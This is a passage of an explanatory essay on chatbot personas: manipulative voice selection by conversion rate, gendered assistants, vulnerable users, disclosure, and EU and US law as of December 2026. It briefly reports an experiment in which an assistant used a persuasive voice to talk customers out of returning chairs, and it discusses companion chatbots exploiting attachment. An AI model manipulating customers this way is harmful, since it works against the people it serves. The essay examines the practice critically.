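Legal sources differ on where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act*, the legal researcher Théo Antunes defines persuasion as convincing people through logical reasoning. By that standard, a voice that people find pleasant wouldn't count as persuasion. The European Commission's guidelines are more permissive. As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes them, they allow an AI system to appeal to emotions as well as reason if it "explains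 the AI System's objectives and functioning". The law firm Wiggin lists transparency, user consent and whether the system is designed to undermine autonomy among the relevant factors.

These ideas suggest that a cue is manipulative if it works by giving customers a false impression of something that matters to their decision, or if it would stop working once they knew why the company chose it.

Suppose a furniture shop tries ten voices on its customers and keeps the one with the highest conversion rate, the share of customers who buy. That voice might sell best because it is the clearest and more people understand the delivery terms, which would pass both parts of the test. It might instead sell best because it sounds like a man with twenty years in the trade. The software has no such experience, so the voice would then fail the first part.

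A voice could also sell more because it puts people in a good mood. That doesn't mislead anyone about the chair, so the case depends on the second part of the test. The shop could tell some customers why it picked the voice and see whether the voice still sells more. It would also need to give a similar notice to customers who hear an ordinary voice, because the notice itself might put people off.

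Conversion figures alone can't distinguish these cases, but returns would help. Here is an invented example with 10,000 customers for each voice:

| | Old voice | New voice |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who buy a chair | 500 | 600 |
| Buyers who return it | 50 | 110 |
| Chairs kept | 450 | 490 |

The new voice raises sales by 20 per cent, and the return rate rises from 10 to about 18 per cent. If the 500 people who would have bought anyway still return chairs at the old rate, then 60 of the 100 extra buyers sent theirs back, so the voice has mostly sold chairs to people who didn't want them. Returns understate regret because sending back a chair is a nuisance. The measure also fails if the shop uses a persuasive voice to talk people out of returning things, as the assistant in Zhang and colleagues' experiment tried to do.

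Choosing a chatbot's voice because it raised conversions isn't manipulative in itself. But choosing this way can favour a misleading voice as readily as a clear one, and the shop won't know which it has unless it checks.

### Do gendered personas reinforce stereotypes?

Critics object mainly to assistants that are female by default and designed to be obedient. *Are AI Agents Contributing to Gender Stereotypes?* (Carroll) summarises an essay by Ramona Vijeyarasa, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, who argues that female voices, deferential answers and playful deflections "create a permissive environment for gendered aggression". A man who gets used to shouting at a female assistant might find it easier to shout at a woman. *Operationalizing Perceptions of Agent Gender* (Seaborn, Steeds and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to designers who have never experienced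 sexism. They may give a servile assistant a woman's voice and have it respond to abuse with silly replies.

Vijeyarasa, citing a 2025 study, reports that up to half of exchanges between people and machines were verbally abusive. "Up to" suggests that half is the highest figure rather than a typical one. The figure also doesn't show that female voices attract the abuse, because people also swear at machines that have no voice, such as printers. Bazazi and colleagues offer better evidence that gender matters. In their game, players exploited partners labelled female more than those labelled male.

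That result shows people applying gender stereotypes to machines. The critics claim that the habit then carries over from machines to women, which is much harder to test. Researchers would have to randomly assign households a male or female assistant, wait perhaps a year, and measure how the members treat women. Without such an experiment, the claim is plausible but unproven.

Designers often defend female assistants by arguing that users prefer familiar personas. This argument has some support, since people seem to expect chatbots to fit gender stereotypes. Designers can also say that it isn't their job to change what customers like.

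But familiarity is a weak defence of female voices when the industry created it. If most assistants have had female voices, people will find them familiar, but they might have grown just as used to something else. The commercial case is also weak. In the experiments that gave each participant a single chatbot or voice, its gender made little or no difference to trust, so a company would probably lose little by changing it. A harm to women could matter even if it were small for each user, because one default voice can reach millions of homes.

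Seaborn and colleagues fall between the two sides. They think designers should meet users' needs and expectations, but stress that designers can impose an agent on people, who may not perceive it as intended. For example, Pepper, a robot with an ambiguous design, may come across as a boy in Japan and a woman in the West.

One paper's main contribution is a framework for studying agents' gender, based on a review of earlier research. A third of the reviewed studies varied an agent's gender without measuring what gender people perceived. Under the framework, researchers should state their terms, underlying theory and measures explicitly. According to the paper, sound measurement means starting from a concept, defining it, picking indicators for each part of the definition and only then collecting answers.

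The answers a survey offers can decide its result. In Wong and Kim's studies, the male default nearly vanished once people could answer "neutral". Seaborn and colleagues warn that researchers who expect only two genders may distort their findings in this way. A company that wants to advertise its assistant as gender-neutral would likewise have to ask users how they perceive its gender, with "no gender" among the possible answers, and probably ask again in each country.

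### Children, older people and lonely people

The third objection is that persona cues work best on people who are least able to resist them. *The Impact of Persuasion Literacy Training on Anthropomorphization, Privacy, and Self-Determined Interactions* (Markus, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reviews research suggesting that people talk to an assistant more often and more personally when they see it as a friend, and share more sensitive data with one presented as a health expert. It also mentions Amazon patents on detecting a user's emotional and physical state, such as exhaustion or coughing, to personalise recommendations. A company could use such a system to make its offer when someone is ill or tired.

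Older people seem to pay less attention to a chatbot's persona than younger people do, which is reassuring. But the older participants in Goodman's experiment were more willing to follow the assistant's advice, whichever voice gave it. An older person may therefore lose more by following a bad assistant's advice, even if its voice makes no difference.

If some people respond more strongly to a warm voice, making the voice less warm protects them. If they instead trust any assistant too readily, or have more to lose from a bad decision, changing the voice does little, and the company has to make its advice safer.

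Researchers know less about how children respond to persona cues, because the main experiments recruited adults. A ten-year-old may not respond to a cheerful cartoon character as an adult does. Children may also be less likely to realise that a company chose the character to sell them something.

A warm persona may help lonely people. Fang and colleagues found that voice chatbots at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence more than text chatbots did, but the advantage shrank among people who used them a lot. Heavier use was associated with more loneliness, although lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. A rule that removes the warmth could hurt the people it is meant to protect. A more targeted rule would stop companion chatbots from using a user's attachment to sell them things or keep them from logging off.

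### Would disclosure, neutral defaults or choice help?

Disclosure usually means telling people they are talking to a machine. It corrects the belief that a chatbot named Emma is a person, but not the impression that it is kind or experienced. Most users of an app called an "AI assistant" know it is a machine and may respond to its voice anyway. In the truck-driver experiment, disclosure lowered the response rate, but humanlike speech still made drivers more interested in the load.

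Telling people why a company chose its chatbot's voice would address manipulation more directly, but few companies want their chatbot to open by saying that its voice was chosen to increase sales. Customers might also soon ignore the notice, as they do with cookie banners.

Teaching people to recognise persuasion is another option. Markus and colleagues gave students two online modules, one on why people see machines as human and one on spotting and resisting persuasion. The training improved students' understanding of how assistants persuade and their ability to recognise when they do it, and students saw the assistants as less humanlike afterwards. The hypotheses were about knowledge, trust, privacy and reflection, so it's still unclear whether trained people buy less of what they don't need. Students who finish a course are also easier to reach than the people most at risk.

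A gender-neutral default would address the stereotype objection, seemingly without reducing trust. Brünker and colleagues' participants trusted a chatbot with no name or voice as much as one named Pia or Tom. But text personas and voices meant to be neutral can come across as masculine, so replacing female assistants with them might in practice make the assistants male. A text chatbot with no name and an abstract icon can get closer to neutral than a voice can.

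Pias and colleagues recommend letting users choose the voice. This removes one concern, because the company no longer picks the voice that sells most. Customers choose for their own reasons, and a woman who dislikes being served by a submissive female character can switch it off.

Letting customers choose a voice may also make the assistant more persuasive. They will presumably choose one they like, and in Pias and colleagues' data, people who liked a voice also tended to find it convincing and trustworthy. If Chen is right about enjoyment, they will also worry less about security. These links are only correlations, however. The company also learns what kind of voice each customer likes, which it could use elsewhere, such as in advertising.

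An experiment could separate the two effects. One group would choose a voice from a menu. Each person in a second group would get the voice that one person in the first group had picked, so both groups would hear the same mix of voices. The assistant would then recommend some good products and some bad ones. If the people who chose their voice followed more of the bad recommendations, choice would have made the assistant more persuasive without making its users more careful.

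Letting people choose a voice probably protects them from a company's voice testing, but not from the effects of the voice itself. It also doesn't protect people who keep the default, as most regular users of language models in Britain do. The default voice therefore matters more than the number of alternatives. A company could reduce the risk by letting customers choose and not using sales figures to pick the default or the other voices on offer.

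### The law in December 2026

These are the main rules that could apply to a chatbot's persona in the EU and the United States:

| Rule | Applies since | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | 2 February 2025 | Bans manipulative or deceptive AI techniques that cause significant harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | 2 February 2025 | Bans AI that harmfully exploits people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age |
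| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | Requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | December 2007 | Bans unfair, misleading and aggressive sales practices |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5 | 1938, for consumer practices | Bans unfair or deceptive business practices |
| California SB 1001 | 1 July 2019 | Bans bots that hide what they are in order to sell things or win votes |
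| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Sets safety and disclosure rules for companion chatbots |

None of these rules regulates a chatbot's apparent age, gender or tone in itself. Where the AI Act mentions age, it means the age of the person the system exploits. A shop may give its chatbot the voice of an 18-year-old woman or a 70-year-old man, and has a legal problem only if the voice misleads or harms someone.

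The AI Act's original bans took effect in February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act to add bans on AI for making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the amended text in EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

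**Manipulation under the AI Act.** The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must hold. Someone must sell, supply or use an AI system. The system must use techniques that are subliminal (beyond conscious awareness), purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The techniques must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make one they would not otherwise have made. This must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

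The furniture shop's voice would almost certainly not be prohibited. It might meet the second condition if customers had no idea that it was influencing them, but buying an unnecessary chair isn't a significant harm. Using the same voice to sell a loan to someone who can't repay it would be more serious. The European Commission gives the example of a chatbot that uses hidden signals, or exploits emotional dependency, to push people into significantly harmful financial decisions.

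The ban also covers techniques that cause the distortion unintentionally. A notice about the voice wouldn't always be a defence, since the ban can apply even when people know about the influence but can't resist it. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Partly because the penalties are so severe, the Commission wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly.

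**Disclosure under the AI Act.** Article 50(1) is the disclosure rule that most companies with a chatbot will encounter. It applies to the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the rule can cover systems that start the conversation, such as those making outbound sales calls. A simple rule-based auto-reply doesn't count as AI, so the rule doesn't apply to it, even if it has a human name such as "Emma".

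Providers don't have to disclose that a system is AI when this is obvious. A human-sounding voice or a profile picture of a person makes it less obvious, which makes it harder for a company to rely on this exception. The Commission wants the exception limited to cases where there is almost no doubt. It also rejects several forms of disclosure as inadequate, such as a notice found only in the terms and conditions or a bot merely calling itself an "assistant".

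One clear notice before the first exchange will usually be enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier situations, including conversations with children or older people, financial advice, complaints, and companion chatbots that users may become attached to. These guidelines, like those on manipulation, aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Two related duties also affect voices. Providers must mark synthetic audio so that software can detect it, and Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Listeners can't hear this mark, so it doesn't replace the spoken notice. A company must also inform people if its system uses biometric data, such as their voice, to recognise their emotions or sort them into categories. An assistant that detects irritation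 in a customer's voice and switches to a gentler tone could fall under that duty. A company that uses the gentle tone with all customers, without analysing their voices, doesn't have it.

**Consumer law in the EU.** For ordinary selling, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is probably more important than Article 5, because it doesn't require significant harm. The test is whether a practice is likely to make the average consumer take a buying decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and regulators don't have to prove that anyone did. The European Commission notes that even accurate information can mislead if the way a trader presents it distorts the decision, and that the Court of Justice accepts that the average consumer may have cognitive biases.

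When a company picks voices by conversion rate, its own tests are good evidence that the voice changes what people buy. Influencing purchases this way breaks the law only if the practice also misleads consumers, puts improper pressure on them, or falls short of the care expected of an honest trader while impairing their ability to decide. Using a pleasant voice to read accurate prices does none of these, but having it claim years of personal experience with the product probably misleads consumers.

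The directive gives extra protection to groups who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could foresee the effect on them. A toy shop with a cartoon chatbot should therefore consider how a child would respond to it.

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act works in a similar way. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. A chatbot that falsely claims to have worked in furniture could be deceptive. It would be much harder to argue that a warm tone amounts to a claim, and few customers suffer substantial injury from one.

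California's SB 1001 makes it illegal to use an online bot with the intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the conversation and sell them something. A company that discloses the bot is not liable under this law, whatever name or voice the bot uses.

SB 243 comes closest to regulating personas. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, and its definition includes the phrase "anthropomorphic features". Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it's human, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break, and it must take steps to keep the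 chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

A chatbot's human features help decide whether SB 243 covers it, but the operator can still give a companion any age, gender or tone. The law excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service, so a shopping assistant with the same name and voice as a companion would usually fall outside it.
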